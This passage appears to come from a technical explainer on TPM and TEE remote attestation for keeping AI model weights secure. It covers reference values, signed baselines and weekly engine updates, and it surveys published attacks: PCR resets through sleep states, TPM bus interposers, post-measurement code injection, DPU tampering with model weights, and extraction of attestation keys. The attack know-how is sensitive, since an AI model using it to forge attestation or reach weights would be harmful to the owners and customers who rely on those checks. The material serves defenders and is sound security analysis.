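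The order of measurement can also vary. If a server loads five drivers in parallel and measures each one as it arrives, they can arrive in 120 different orders and leave up to 120 different values in the register. Unmitigated Risk applies this problem to the whole boot process, and says the Trusted Computing Group has warned that a single good value may never exist. Fedorkow and colleagues give almost the same warning, but only about operating system code. For the firmware, bootloader and kernel, they expect a fixed sequence and one good value per register. A log of files that programs open later, such as IMA's, has no fixed sequence, so the problem mostly affects the later part of the chain.

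"Boot order" can also mean the list of devices from which a server tries to start. ZEDEDA manages computers at remote sites, and its *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* names a change to this list as the most common reason PCR 1 changes. Plugging in a bootable USB stick can change the list. The guide adds that some manufacturers don't record everything the specification lists for PCR 1, so an administrator may need the logs from before and after a change to find its cause.

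Firmware events are the hardest to interpret. Unmitigated Risk reports that the log entry for a block of firmware often contains only a memory address and a size. It also reports that Dell puts undocumented configuration data into PCR 6, and that Intel requires a non-disclosure agreement for some details of Boot Guard, which checks and measures the earliest firmware. Published PCR conventions reserve PCR 6 for vendor-specific measurements, but the claims about Intel and Dell are supported only by the practitioner's account.

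Garrett's *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* describes a log that is wrong. Boot Guard sends its measurements to the TPM before the main firmware starts, and the firmware later recalculates them for the log. If the firmware recalculates them incorrectly, the replay fails even on an uncompromised server, and the verifier can't confirm from PCR 7 whether secure boot was on.

Better documentation helps. Dasharo, a firmware supplier, publishes a list of the measurements its firmware makes. But it warns that failing to reconstruct a register's value doesn't necessarily mean the firmware is at fault, because programs the firmware starts, such as GRUB, add their own measurements.

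### What the standards ask of suppliers

According to Unmitigated Risk, the standards for publishing reference values are ready, but manufacturers have no obligation to use them. The standards largely support the second claim.

The article cites RFC 9683 (Fedorkow et al.) for a rule that software suppliers "MUST" provide signed reference values, but the word appears in a list of assumptions that simplify the design. The RFC is also informational and covers routers, switches and firewalls, so it can't oblige a server manufacturer to publish anything. It also allows reference values to come from the owner's own idea of a "known good system".

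CoRIM, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, is a compact format for signed reference values. OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, the specification for a firmware project, shows how a verifier would use it:

1. The device includes the address of its manifest in its signed evidence.
2. The verifier downloads the manifest and checks the signature against an authority it already trusts.
3. The verifier compares the device's measurements with those in the manifest and then applies its own policy.

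The signature matters because an attacker who could supply a false manifest could make bad software look approved. OpenPRoT doesn't cover how manifests are produced or distributed, and it lists CoRIM as an IETF draft. Calling the format "ready" therefore slightly overstates its status, and even a finished format wouldn't ensure that suppliers provide the values.

Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) covers ordinary computers in more detail. A manifest has a signed file that identifies its creator and one or more files of expected values. These can hold final register values, a complete event log or parts of a log. The specification describes them as a snapshot taken when someone makes or modifies the machine. Even a manufacturer's signed manifest may therefore contain values recorded from a machine. Values calculated independently from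 the software would be better evidence.

A new operating system, a firmware update, a graphics card with its own start-up code or a different boot order can each require a new manifest. In the complete-log format, whoever signs the new manifest vouches for every entry in it. An owner who changes only the boot order must therefore also vouch for the manufacturer's firmware hash, perhaps without being able to check it. The partial-log format avoids this by letting the manufacturer sign the firmware entries and the owner sign the rest.

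Servers with parts from many suppliers need updates even more often. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review, describes a manifest that the server's supplier makes by copying the values from each part's manifest and signing the result. The verifier needs to trust only one signer, but a new version of any part can require a new manifest for the whole server.

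#### How operators fill the gap

Many owners erase a new server and install their own operating system, which can invalidate the manifest that came with it. The Trusted Computing Group advises them to back up the old manifest, create a new one, sign it with the organization's key, and check its measurements with a suitable tool "if available". They can then import the new manifest into the verifier. If no such tool is available, the owner signs the reinstalled server's measurements without this check.

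Operating system suppliers could provide the missing values, but the same specification says this may be impractical if the system loads and measures drivers in parallel.

Unmitigated Risk says that every organization running TPM attestation at scale captures its own reference values from environments it believes to be good. One practitioner can't know this about every organization, but the reimaging advice, Red Hat's instructions and Trzupek's slides all describe some form of capture, so the practice isn't limited to one employer.

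A trusted test machine is still a safer source for these values than each production server. Either way, the operator should note which entries came from a supplier and which came from a capture, because a reviewer can't tell them apart later from the hashes.

According to Unmitigated Risk, signed measurements from firmware vendors would help more than any other change. It compares the present situation with web certificates, where nobody could detect wrongly issued certificates for years, until public logs made them visible. The comparison is encouraging, but browser makers could refuse certificates that weren't in a log, and no single verifier has that much power over server manufacturers. A few very large buyers might have enough power if they bought only servers with published measurements.

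### Four ways to check a server

The article ranks four verification methods, listed below from strongest to weakest, and reports that the stronger ones cost more to run.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What a legitimate update does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact PCR match | The registers hold values on the owner's list | The check fails until someone adds the new values |
| Event-log policy | The log's hashes match the quote, and the entries satisfy the owner's rules | The check passes if the new entry satisfies the rules |
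| Signed baseline | Someone with the signing key approved these register values | The check fails until that person signs the new values |
| Node identity only | A particular TPM answered | Nothing, and a malicious change does nothing either |

Exact matching suits systems in which one image produces one predictable measurement. The article's examples are Intel's SGX and AWS Nitro Enclaves. According to the article, the industry has moved to event-log policies for ordinary servers, and the attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft use them.

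Intel's current documentation confirms this for its own service. It recommends event logs as a way around the "fragility" of PCR values and says users often don't need to know the measurement, because they can check the event's data and let the replay verify the hash. This works only if the verifier can check the data against the hash, so it doesn't work when the data is just a descriptive label such as "approved kernel".

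Unmitigated Risk also claims that an event-log policy can handle a firmware update without new reference values, but this depends on the policy's rules. A rule that the kernel must carry the supplier's signature still works after an update, but it also accepts last year's vulnerable kernel. Keylime's documentation recommends the stricter approach of checking the hashes of the bootloader and every other program the firmware launches during start-up against a list of legitimate, current versions. The owner then has to add one hash after each update.

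The ranking is therefore less reliable than it looks. A signed baseline that fixes every register can be stricter than an event-log policy that accepts anything with a supplier's signature. If a careful person signs only values calculated from a reproducible build, and nobody misuses the key, a signed baseline gives the same assurance as an exact list of those values.

Node identity alone is the weakest check, because the altered kernel on the example server would pass. The TPM itself may also be flawed. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026), which covers two vulnerabilities in the standard TPM reference code, warns engineers to take extra care when they use TPM attestation to confirm that the TPM itself has been patched.

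According to the article, most operators will probably mix methods. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* recommends controlling access to a key only with registers whose contents are predictable, and using registers with unpredictable contents to validate a log. For example, an owner could combine the methods by sealing a key to the kernel's register and using a log-based policy for IMA's register, which changes constantly.

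### Updating the inference engine every week

Suppose the owner of the example server compiles a new inference engine every week. A launcher on the server measures the engine into a dedicated register, which starts at zero. It does this before the weight loader requests the key, so that the decision to release the key can depend on the measurement.

This week's engine has a measurement of 43, so with the earlier toy hash its register becomes H(0043) = 06. Next week's engine has a measurement of 46, which gives H(0046) = 79. The register for the bootloader, kernel and loader stays at 89, so the owner doesn't need new reference values for them. If the owner instead put the engine on the verified disk image, each release would need a new reference value for the whole image.

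If an update restarts the engine without rebooting the server, the register still holds 06 from the old engine, so the new measurement produces H(0646) = 22. A server that rebooted during the update has 79 in its register instead, although it runs the same engine. After four weekly updates, servers that last rebooted in different weeks can show four different values. An owner who uses exact matching or signed baselines should therefore reboot for every update. An event-log policy can handle both histories, but the owner has to decide whether it should accept the old engine's entry.

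The owner compiles the engine and can calculate both 46 and 79 before the release, so missing supplier values aren't an obstacle here. What takes work every week is approval:

| Method | Weekly work | Who approves the engine | What happens to a key sealed in the TPM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact PCR match | Add 79 before the rollout and remove 06 afterwards | Anyone who can edit the list | It stays locked until someone reseals it to 79 |
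| Event-log policy | Add 46 to the approved hashes and later remove 43 | Anyone who can edit the policy | The TPM can't read the log, so a key service has to apply this policy |
| Signed baseline | Sign 89 and 79 together and send the signature with the engine | Anyone who can use the signing key | The sealed key doesn't change, and the new signature unlocks it |
| Node identity only | None | Nobody | Any engine can use a key that depends only on the TPM |

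The owner can avoid the lockout in the first row by resealing the key to 79 before the reboot. A machine that the attacker doesn't control should calculate the new value and authorize the change. If the server did both automatically, its current software would determine which software gets the key after the reboot, and a compromised server could reseal the key to an altered engine.

The owner also has to know every register the sealed key depends on. According to ZEDEDA's *TPM PCR Index Security Implications*, the company's operating system protects its encrypted storage partly with PCR 3, although it measures nothing into that register. PCR 3 records the configuration of add-in devices. A technician who changes a storage controller's settings could therefore prevent the TPM from unsealing a key without changing any software that the owner updates.

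The order of work matters more in a large fleet. If the owner installs the new engine everywhere before approving 79, every server fails at its next reboot and none can decrypt the weights. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes machine-learning supercomputers with hundreds of racks and almost no spare capacity, where widespread failures would leave the entire machine idle. It warns that one faulty attestation result could condemn hardware worth millions. Keylime's threat model treats a wrongly failed check as a successful attack because it could cause failures across a network. The owner should try each release on a few servers first and keep both engines on the approved list until the rollout ends.

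Capturing the new value from a production server every week would be easier than calculating it, but it would add 52 first-use enrolments a year, each of which could record a compromised state.

### Moving trust to the signing key

With ordinary sealing, the TPM stores a policy that names the register values. With a signed baseline, the policy names a public key instead:

1. The owner seals the weight key once, under a policy that accepts any register values signed with the baseline key.
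2. For each release, the owner signs a statement of the approved values, in this case 89 and 79.
3. After booting, the server gives its TPM the statement and the signature.
4. The TPM checks the signature, compares the statement with its registers, and releases the weight key if both are correct.

Unmitigated Risk calls this the PolicyAuthorize pattern and names two open-source projects, System Transparency and pcr-oracle, that document or support it. systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, uses a signed policy over PCR 11 for one of its protected storage areas. The evidence for the mechanism therefore goes beyond one practitioner's report, but it doesn't measure how well owners protect their signing keys.

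A weekly update no longer requires anyone to reseal the weight key, but an attacker who steals the baseline key can now approve any register value. They could sign 53, the value for the altered kernel, and the TPM would release the weight key without raising an alarm. With a recorded value, the attacker would have to change the record or reseal the key on each server, whereas one stolen baseline key works on every server that trusts it.

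An honest signer can also approve a bad value. If the signer captures 53 from a compromised server, the signature turns a first-use record into an official baseline for the whole fleet. A verifier can use the signature to confirm who approved the value, but not whether that person calculated it from source code or copied it from the server.

Old signatures are also a problem, because a TPM will accept any baseline the owner has signed unless the policy provides a way to retire it. After a year of weekly releases, the owner has signed 52 baselines, so the old-kernel attack on ordinary sealing also works here, with any of 52 engines. The Trusted Computing Group notes that issuing a new manifest doesn't necessarily invalidate the old one, because some machines may still need it. Revoking the signer's certificate invalidates everything the key has signed, including the current release. A key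 service can instead refuse individual baselines. For local sealing, the policy can include a version counter stored in the TPM, and raising the counter disables older baselines.

The method's value depends on who signs. If the build system signs each engine automatically, anyone who takes over the build system can approve malicious code. It is safer to give the baseline key to someone outside the build team, who compiles the source on a separate machine and signs only if the result is also 46, though this takes time every week. The Trusted Computing Group points out that an unexplained hash doesn't help if a government forces a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. A signature from the same provider wouldn't help either, so an owner who worries about that case has to keep the baseline key away from the provider and check each release before signing it.

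## What attacks on TPMs and attested hardware have shown

A valid quote can be wrong about what a machine is running, so an owner who calculates every expected measurement and protects the baseline key can still send the weight key to the wrong software. Researchers have made TPM registers hold measurements of software that wasn't running, changed programs after a machine measured them, and copied the keys that sign attestation evidence. Each attack breaks a different assumption behind a valid quote, so a defence against one often doesn't stop the others.

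### Resetting the registers and replaying good measurements

On the example server, the altered kernel can't erase its measurement of 15 because the register returns to zero only when the machine restarts. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues found a way around this rule using only software. Their attacker has full administrative control and can replace the bootloader and kernel, but has no physical access and can't install arbitrary firmware.

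The weakness was in how computers preserve the TPM's state during sleep. Sleep cuts the TPM's power, so the operating system is supposed to have the TPM save its registers first, and the firmware has them restored on waking. A hostile kernel can skip the save. Under the older TPM 1.2 specification, a TPM with nothing to restore enters a failure mode until the machine restarts. A TPM 2.0 reported an error but then accepted a fresh start, with its registers at zero. The specification called for the firmware to take "corrective action" but did not define it.

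The attacker can then send the TPM the measurements of a normal boot, which are in the event log. On the example server, the register would hold 53 after a boot with the altered kernel. After the sleep, the attacker sends 31, 62 and 74, and the register holds 89. The nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine and the replayed log matches.

Han and colleagues tested 11 combinations of computer and TPM. All six with TPM 2.0 allowed the reset, and on five of them the replay reproduced the normal values. It failed on the sixth because that machine's firmware listed measurements in its log that it had never sent to the TPM. None of the five combinations with TPM 1.2 was vulnerable. The same Dell desktop, with the same firmware, was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 but not with a TPM 1.2, which suggests that the flaw comes from the newer specification more than from any one manufacturer.

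They also attacked late launch through tboot, an open-source program that performs it on Intel processors. The processor measured tboot's code but not some writable memory that determined which functions tboot used to reach the TPM. An attacker who changed that memory before the machine slept could forge the late-launch registers when it woke, with either TPM version.

When the paper appeared, the tboot project had accepted a fix, but Intel and Dell were still preparing firmware patches for the sleep flaw. The researchers recommended that TPM 2.0 adopt the older failure mode. Until a machine has the patch, its owner can turn off sleep in the firmware settings, which has little downside on a server that runs models all day.

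Neither trust on first use nor an independent reference value would detect the forgery, because the forged value matches the expected 89. A quote taken between the reboot and the sleep would show 53, but the altered kernel can ignore requests until it has forged the value. The key service should therefore treat a long delay in replying as suspicious. It can also check the TPM's reset count, which rises after the forged start. An ordinary reboot raises the count too, so the owner needs a separate record of when the server restarted.

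### Intercepting the connection to a separate TPM

The example server's TPM is a separate chip that receives measurements over wires on the motherboard. The security company sigma star explained in January 2026 that someone with a probe on those wires can read the traffic. They can even read a sealed key as it returns to the processor, unless the software has turned on the TPM's optional encryption, which not all software does by default.

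An interposer, a device placed between the two chips, can also drop and replace messages. To hide an altered kernel, it has to remove the true measurement as well as add a false one. When the bootloader sends 15 for the altered kernel, the interposer passes on 62 instead, and the genuine TPM later signs 89.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft released for public review in May, describes harder cases. It gives a threat model and a proposed defence, but no test results. In one case, the interposer sends the true measurements to a second TPM, possibly a software imitation, while sending the expected ones to the genuine TPM. It then reconnects the genuine TPM, and the server gets every reply it expects. In another, the interposer signals to the TPM that the server has rebooted, so the registers return to zero while the altered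 kernel keeps running.

The proposed defence relies on a small root of trust inside the processor's own package, where an interposer on the motherboard can't reach it:

1. The root of trust measures the early firmware and derives a key that depends on both the processor and those measurements. Different firmware gets a different key.
2. The firmware records the TPM's identity in the root of trust and uses the key to open an authenticated, encrypted session with that TPM.
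3. The firmware leaves a marker in the TPM that any reset erases. Only early firmware can recreate it, so a reset without a real reboot leaves it missing.
4. If a message disappears or changes, the server's software gives up its own access to the key until the next restart.
5. A remote verifier checks that the processor, firmware and TPM belong together.

The draft describes a version for TPMs that support SPDM, a standard for secure messages between devices, and a stopgap for those that don't. Its preferred option is to record measurements inside the processor instead of relying on the separate TPM for them. Because the draft includes a warning not to design products from it yet, owners can't assume that a new server has this protection.

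Linux has offered a partial defence since version 6.10, according to sigma star. The TPM changes one of its internal secrets at every reset, so a key derived from that secret changes too. The bootloader passes the key's name to the kernel, and a later check can detect whether the TPM was reset in between. As of January 2026, systemd's disk encryption didn't use this check.

An attacker may be able to intercept traffic between the processor and the TPM without visiting the data centre. Some motherboards already have a programmable logic chip between the two, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that an attacker who gains remote access to that chip might use it as an interposer.

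Trust on first use would not detect a well-made interposer, because the genuine TPM still signs with the enrolled key and the register still reads 89. It would detect an attacker replacing the TPM with a different one. It could also record which processor and TPM arrived together, which would reveal a later swap but not one made during delivery.

Securing the wires also doesn't protect the example server's memory, which is unencrypted. A technician could let the approved software obtain the weight key normally, then read the weights from memory. The Trusted Computing Group's threat model excludes attacks that read secrets from memory.

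### TPMs that share a machine with other software

A TPM chip can have its own faults. Sigma star cites the 2017 ROCA flaw, which made millions of Infineon TPMs produce weak RSA keys. It also says most commercial TPMs reach only the lower two of four levels in a common standard for tamper resistance. But a separate chip at least keeps its keys away from the server's other software.

A firmware TPM runs in a protected part of the main processor, so it has no external wires for an interposer to cut. But sigma star warns that any flaw in this protected environment can expose all of the TPM's keys, and gives faulTPM, an attack on some AMD processors, as an example. The environment also has to store the TPM's state. Some flash memory chips have counters meant to stop an attacker from restoring an old copy of saved state. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an interposer for these chips and reports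 weaknesses in how both Intel and AMD used the counters. On AMD, the attack works even if the flash chip has no flaw. If a firmware TPM's version counter depended on this protection, an attacker who restored an old copy could make retired baselines valid again.

A vTPM is the weakest of the three because it is ordinary software on the machine that hosts the virtual machine, and its registers and private keys are data in its memory. Someone who controls the host can set a register to 89 directly, without finding any measurement that leads there. They can also copy the attestation key to another machine, or restore a copy of the vTPM saved before a compromise. Any bug that gives an attacker control of the host therefore also gives them control of the vTPM, even if the bug is unrelated to TPMs. Han and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration by Sharkey, in which a malicious hypervisor ran beneath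 the operating system, intercepted its requests to the TPM and returned forged register values.

The cloud provider's certificate doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that the provider created the vTPM, but the host may have changed since. Trust on first use also fails, because the key and the measurements stay the same. The provider can run the vTPM inside a TEE to keep the host's administrators out, but the vTPM's security then depends on the TEE's.

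### Changing code after measuring it

An attacker may be able to evade attestation without forging anything. *TPM-Attest* (2026) uses a TPM and Linux's IMA to check that game players' computers aren't running cheats. It measures files when programs start, and its tests confirmed that it can't detect code injected later into a running program's memory. This attack requires no hardware, only permission to modify another program's memory or a bug that has the same effect.

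Code injected into the example server's inference engine would likewise leave the register at 89. Trust on first use would not detect the injection, and requesting quotes more often wouldn't help, because each new quote would contain the same load-time measurements. The owner has to make code injection harder, for instance by giving each program as few permissions as possible.

Code running outside the host's processor can also reach the host's memory. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The CNN report *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, published by Scripps News, gives the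 main findings. With access to a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that helps run a data centre, the researchers could read and modify the server's memory. They changed a model's weights in under a minute, and in one test the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

The attack works only if certain security settings are off. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the scenarios were already known in the industry and that strong memory access protections can block them. Two outside experts told CNN the findings were credible, and one said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

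The CNN report describes tampering with weights, not stealing them, and doesn't mention attestation. But an attacker who can modify weights in memory can presumably copy them too, and doing so sends no new measurement to the host's TPM. If a DPU's memory access is unrestricted, its firmware counts as weight-handling code, but a quote from the host may not cover it.

Other work suggests that attackers could realistically get in this way. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes bypassing secure boot on an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU and then attacking the host's memory from the DPU. Lyakhov also works for Eclypsium, but NVIDIA's own security team has found similar problems in baseboard management controllers, the small computers that administrators use to manage servers remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities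 and nine working exploits.

### Copying the keys that sign TEE evidence

Server TEEs from Intel and AMD encrypt their memory to protect it from a DPU that tries to read it or a technician with a probe. The encryption is *deterministic*, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who knows what one block contains can therefore recognise that data whenever it reappears at that address, without decrypting anything.

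Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited this with an interposer between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard for servers. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's kernel to place the relevant data on the memory module being observed. According to a press report quoted by Schneier in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes about three minutes.

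On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, the researchers watched Intel's attestation software produce a signature. The software repeatedly read entries in a table, and its choice of entries depended on a secret number. By matching the encrypted blocks, the researchers recovered the secret number and then the server's attestation key from a single signature. With the key, they could use any computer to sign any TDX quote they liked.

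This also undermines protected GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a verifier checks both the TDX quote and a separate report from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language model front end without TEE protection. A key service that relied on the same evidence would have sent them the weight key.

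The AMD result was narrower. On a Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk's timeline also lists AMD attestation keys among those extracted in the attack, but the researchers claim only the OpenSSL keys in their own summary.

Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap only read the ciphertext. According to *TEE Anchor*, Battering RAM extracted secrets by making several memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

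#### What the vendors had promised

Intel and AMD had excluded physical attacks from their threat models before these results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research also applies to fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and says it doesn't change Intel's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

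The vendors' position is consistent, but many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust whoever holds the machine. Weight Custody Manifest is in this situation because its customers hold the servers. These processors also do not meet RAND's SL4 requirement for a TEE that withstands physical attack.

Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so a full fix needs new hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's older TEE for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues link Intel's move away from that design to its wish to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

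Guarding the data centre does not stop an attacker from extracting a key from a processor bought second-hand and using it to sign a quote that describes the owner's approved software. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will accept that quote. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors that are known to be in secure locations. The service would then reject quotes signed with a key from any other processor, but a technician inside a secure location could still attack a listed one.

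Trust on first use has a similar effect if it records the processor's identity. It would reject a forged quote signed with another processor's key, but not one signed with a key stolen from the enrolled server.

#### Attacks on TEEs without physical access

Attackers can extract some attestation keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the AMD security coprocessor, then uses weak access controls to read the secret seed from which the chip's attestation keys are derived. A machine could then prove that it had the latest updates and still be insecure.

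Software on the host can also learn secrets without running any code in the TEE. *TDXRay* (2026) attacks Intel's TDX from the host's kernel and hypervisor, which a cloud operator controls. In November 2025, the researchers notified Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. In such cases the quote can be accurate, because only the approved code runs in the TEE, but observing that code's activity reveals the weights.

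### Which attackers can get a valid quote

The table assumes that the key service checks the TPM's or processor's certificate, uses a fresh nonce and has correct reference values. A remote intruder starts with no account on the server. An administrator has full rights over the server's operating system, and on a rented machine may control the host too. A technician can open the case. The supplier row is an inference from how measurement works, since none of these experiments involved a malicious supplier.

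| Attacker | Valid quote while unapproved code reads the weights: separate TPM, unencrypted memory | The same, on a server with a TEE | Would trust on first use notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote intruder | Yes, through a bug in the running engine or a DPU that can reach memory | Yes, through a bug in the program inside the TEE | No |
| Administrator | Yes, with a debugger or injected code, or by resetting the registers on an unpatched machine; with a vTPM, control of the host is enough | Yes on AMD EPYC Milan, with a key extracted by software | No, if the forged quote uses the enrolled machine's key |
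| Data-centre technician | Yes, with an interposer on the TPM's connection | Yes on the Intel Xeon tested, with a memory interposer and control of the host's kernel | Only if the quote comes from a different TPM or processor |
| Supplier | Yes, with malicious firmware whose hash the supplier publishes as the expected value | Yes, if the supplier can certify false attestation keys | Not if the change came before enrolment; a malicious update raises the same alarm as a genuine one |

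## Why an attestation claim is hard to narrow or widen

Suppose the owner of the example server has told customers that "hardware attests that only approved code handles plaintext weights". The owner may want to narrow this claim because a technician with an interposer can make it false while every TPM quote stays valid, or widen it after buying a protected GPU. "Rescoping" here means either change, though it isn't an established technical term.

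Making a narrower or wider attestation claim true is harder than rewording it. The new claim can rely only on measurements the machine took, and those measurements don't divide into the same parts as the claim.

### The six parts of a claim

Each part of an attestation claim can be narrow or wide.

| Part | A narrow version | A wide version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code covered | The weight loader | Everything that can read the plaintext, including the GPU's firmware |
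| Machine | The holder of one key | Every machine that has ever held the weights |
| Time | The moment the TPM signed | The whole life of the weights |
| Property asserted | The code has a certain hash | The code doesn't leak weights |
| Attacker resisted | An intruder who changes files | A technician with a memory interposer |
| Source of the reference value | The server's own first measurement | A reproducible build of reviewed source code |

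A short claim leaves most of these parts unstated, and a trusting reader will fill them in generously.

The code covered by an attestation claim can include software on another machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) counts the verifier as part of the trusted computing base, because the guarantee depends on the verifier checking the evidence correctly and comparing it with the right expected measurement. On the property a claim asserts, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, describes a measurement as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion".

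The attacker matters because one successful attack can undo the other five parts. According to *πCreds* (2026), extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". On the reference value, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how fresh the list of expected values is. A list that was correct when it was written may still approve a kernel that researchers have since broken.

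### Cutting the claim down

Suppose the key service enrolled the example server by trust on first use on 3 March and received a matching quote on 1 June. The table narrows the owner's original claim, part by part, to what this evidence supports.

| Part cut | The claim after the cut | Assurance removed | Who may have relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code covered | The TPM attests that the bootloader, kernel and weight loader are approved | The inference engine and the GPU's firmware are approved too | A customer who took "only" literally |
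| Machine | The TPM with the enrolled key attests that the bootloader, kernel and weight loader measured into it are approved | The measurements come from the server in the owner's building, and the owner's other servers are just as sound | A key-release policy that accepts any machine with a passing quote |
| Time | On 1 June, the TPM with the enrolled key signed measurements of an approved bootloader, kernel and weight loader | The same software ran for the rest of the year | An auditor whose certificate covers the year |
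| Property asserted | On 1 June, that TPM signed measurements that match the owner's list | Someone examined the software and judged it safe | An auditor who took "approved" to mean "reviewed" |
| Attacker resisted | On 1 June, that TPM's key signed measurements that match the owner's list | The listed software really ran, even if a technician had tampered with the wiring | A developer who put weights on a server in someone else's data centre |
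| Source of the reference value | A TPM key accepted on 3 March signed, on 1 June, measurements equal to those recorded on 3 March | The software was good in the first place | A key-release policy that treats a match as permission |

The final wording is very hard to falsify. It stays true even if there is an interposer on the TPM's wires, because the key did sign those values. If nobody checked the manufacturer's certificate, the owner should also delete the word "TPM", since a program might hold the key instead.

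Narrowing one part of the claim can require narrowing another. If the reference value is the server's own first measurement, the claim must also leave out the word "approved", because nobody approved anything. Signing the March record as a baseline wouldn't change that.

Changing the wording also doesn't undo actions already taken based on the wider claim. A customer can read the new version and switch providers. An auditor may have to withdraw a certificate for a period that has already passed. The key-release policy is a program that compares values, so it will keep releasing the weight key until someone edits it. Even then, the owner can't recall weights that have already reached a machine that shouldn't have them.

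### What stops an owner from narrowing

Suppose the owner no longer trusts the kernel and wants to claim only that the weight loader hasn't changed. The register holds 89, which depends on the bootloader, the kernel and the loader together. With a new loader (measurement 79), the register would end at 65. With the supplier's updated kernel (measurement 68) and the old loader, it would end at 91. A verifier can't tell from either result which component changed, and with SHA-256 can't work backwards to find out, but can only test guesses about the complete list of measurements.

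The narrower claim depends on the event log, which has a separate entry for the loader. An owner who kept only the final register values from a year of quotes can't make it for that year, even though the TPM signed every quote correctly.

With the log, the owner can show that something reported 74 for the loader. But the kernel took that measurement, so the entry is only as trustworthy as the kernel. The kernel can also read the plaintext weights, whether or not the claim mentions it. *TrustVisor* (McCune, Li and colleagues, 2010) makes the general point that even a computation that needs little from the operating system has most of the operating system, the drivers and the privileged applications in its trusted computing base.

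A claim that a sealed weight key belongs to the weight loader alone is also too narrow. Lee-Thorp contrasts TPM attestation with older schemes in which a chain of certificates ended at one particular program. A TPM's chain ends at a measured configuration of the whole platform, so an owner who seals the key is giving it to that entire configuration.

A claim also can't be widened to cover a period when the necessary evidence wasn't collected. Suppose the launcher began measuring the inference engine on 1 May, and in June a customer asks which engine handled the weights in April. The April quotes don't show this, because nothing was measuring the engine then. Even if the kernel had logged the engine in April, no signature would cover the log entry unless the key service had requested quotes that included that register. The TPM can sign only the register's current value, not the value it held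 in April.

An owner can still switch to a better source for a reference value later. If the kernel's supplier publishes the value 62 in August and the stored log contains the same value, the owner can replace "equal to those recorded on 3 March" with "equal to the supplier's value" for the kernel's entry, back to enrolment. The entry still depends on the bootloader having measured the kernel correctly.

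### Shrinking the code itself

Since the wording can't remove the kernel from the trusted computing base, the owner has to change the machine. Late launch, the processor feature that starts a freshly measured program on a running machine, is one way. McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, describe how it works on AMD processors:

1. The kernel gives a special processor instruction the address of a small block of code.
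2. The processor stops other devices from reaching that block's memory, and turns off interrupts and debugging so that earlier software can't regain control.
3. The processor makes the TPM reset PCR 17 to zero and sends it the block to measure.
4. The processor jumps into the block.

Ordinary software can extend PCR 17 but can't reset it. A reboot sets the register to −1 instead of zero, so a verifier can distinguish a late launch from a restart. If the example server started its weight loader with a late launch, the toy register would hold H(0074) = 44 whether the approved kernel or the altered one had been running beforehand, because the kernel's measurement would no longer affect the result.

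Flicker uses this to run a small piece of an application while the rest of the machine is paused. When the piece finishes, Flicker erases the piece's secrets, extends PCR 17 with measurements of its inputs and outputs and then with a fixed constant, and resumes the operating system. The constant prevents later software from attributing its own measurements to the finished piece or unsealing that piece's secrets. Flicker adds as few as 250 lines to an application's trusted code. Useful applications need more of Flicker's code, such as the optional cryptography module, which has 2,262 lines.

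In one demonstration, McCune and colleagues changed an SSH server so that users' passwords existed in plaintext only during a Flicker session, where even a compromised operating system couldn't read them. The time between entering a password and starting the SSH session rose from about 10 milliseconds to 940, mostly because unsealing a key with the TPM took about 905 milliseconds. Those figures come from 2008 hardware, and the researchers expected later hardware to be much faster.

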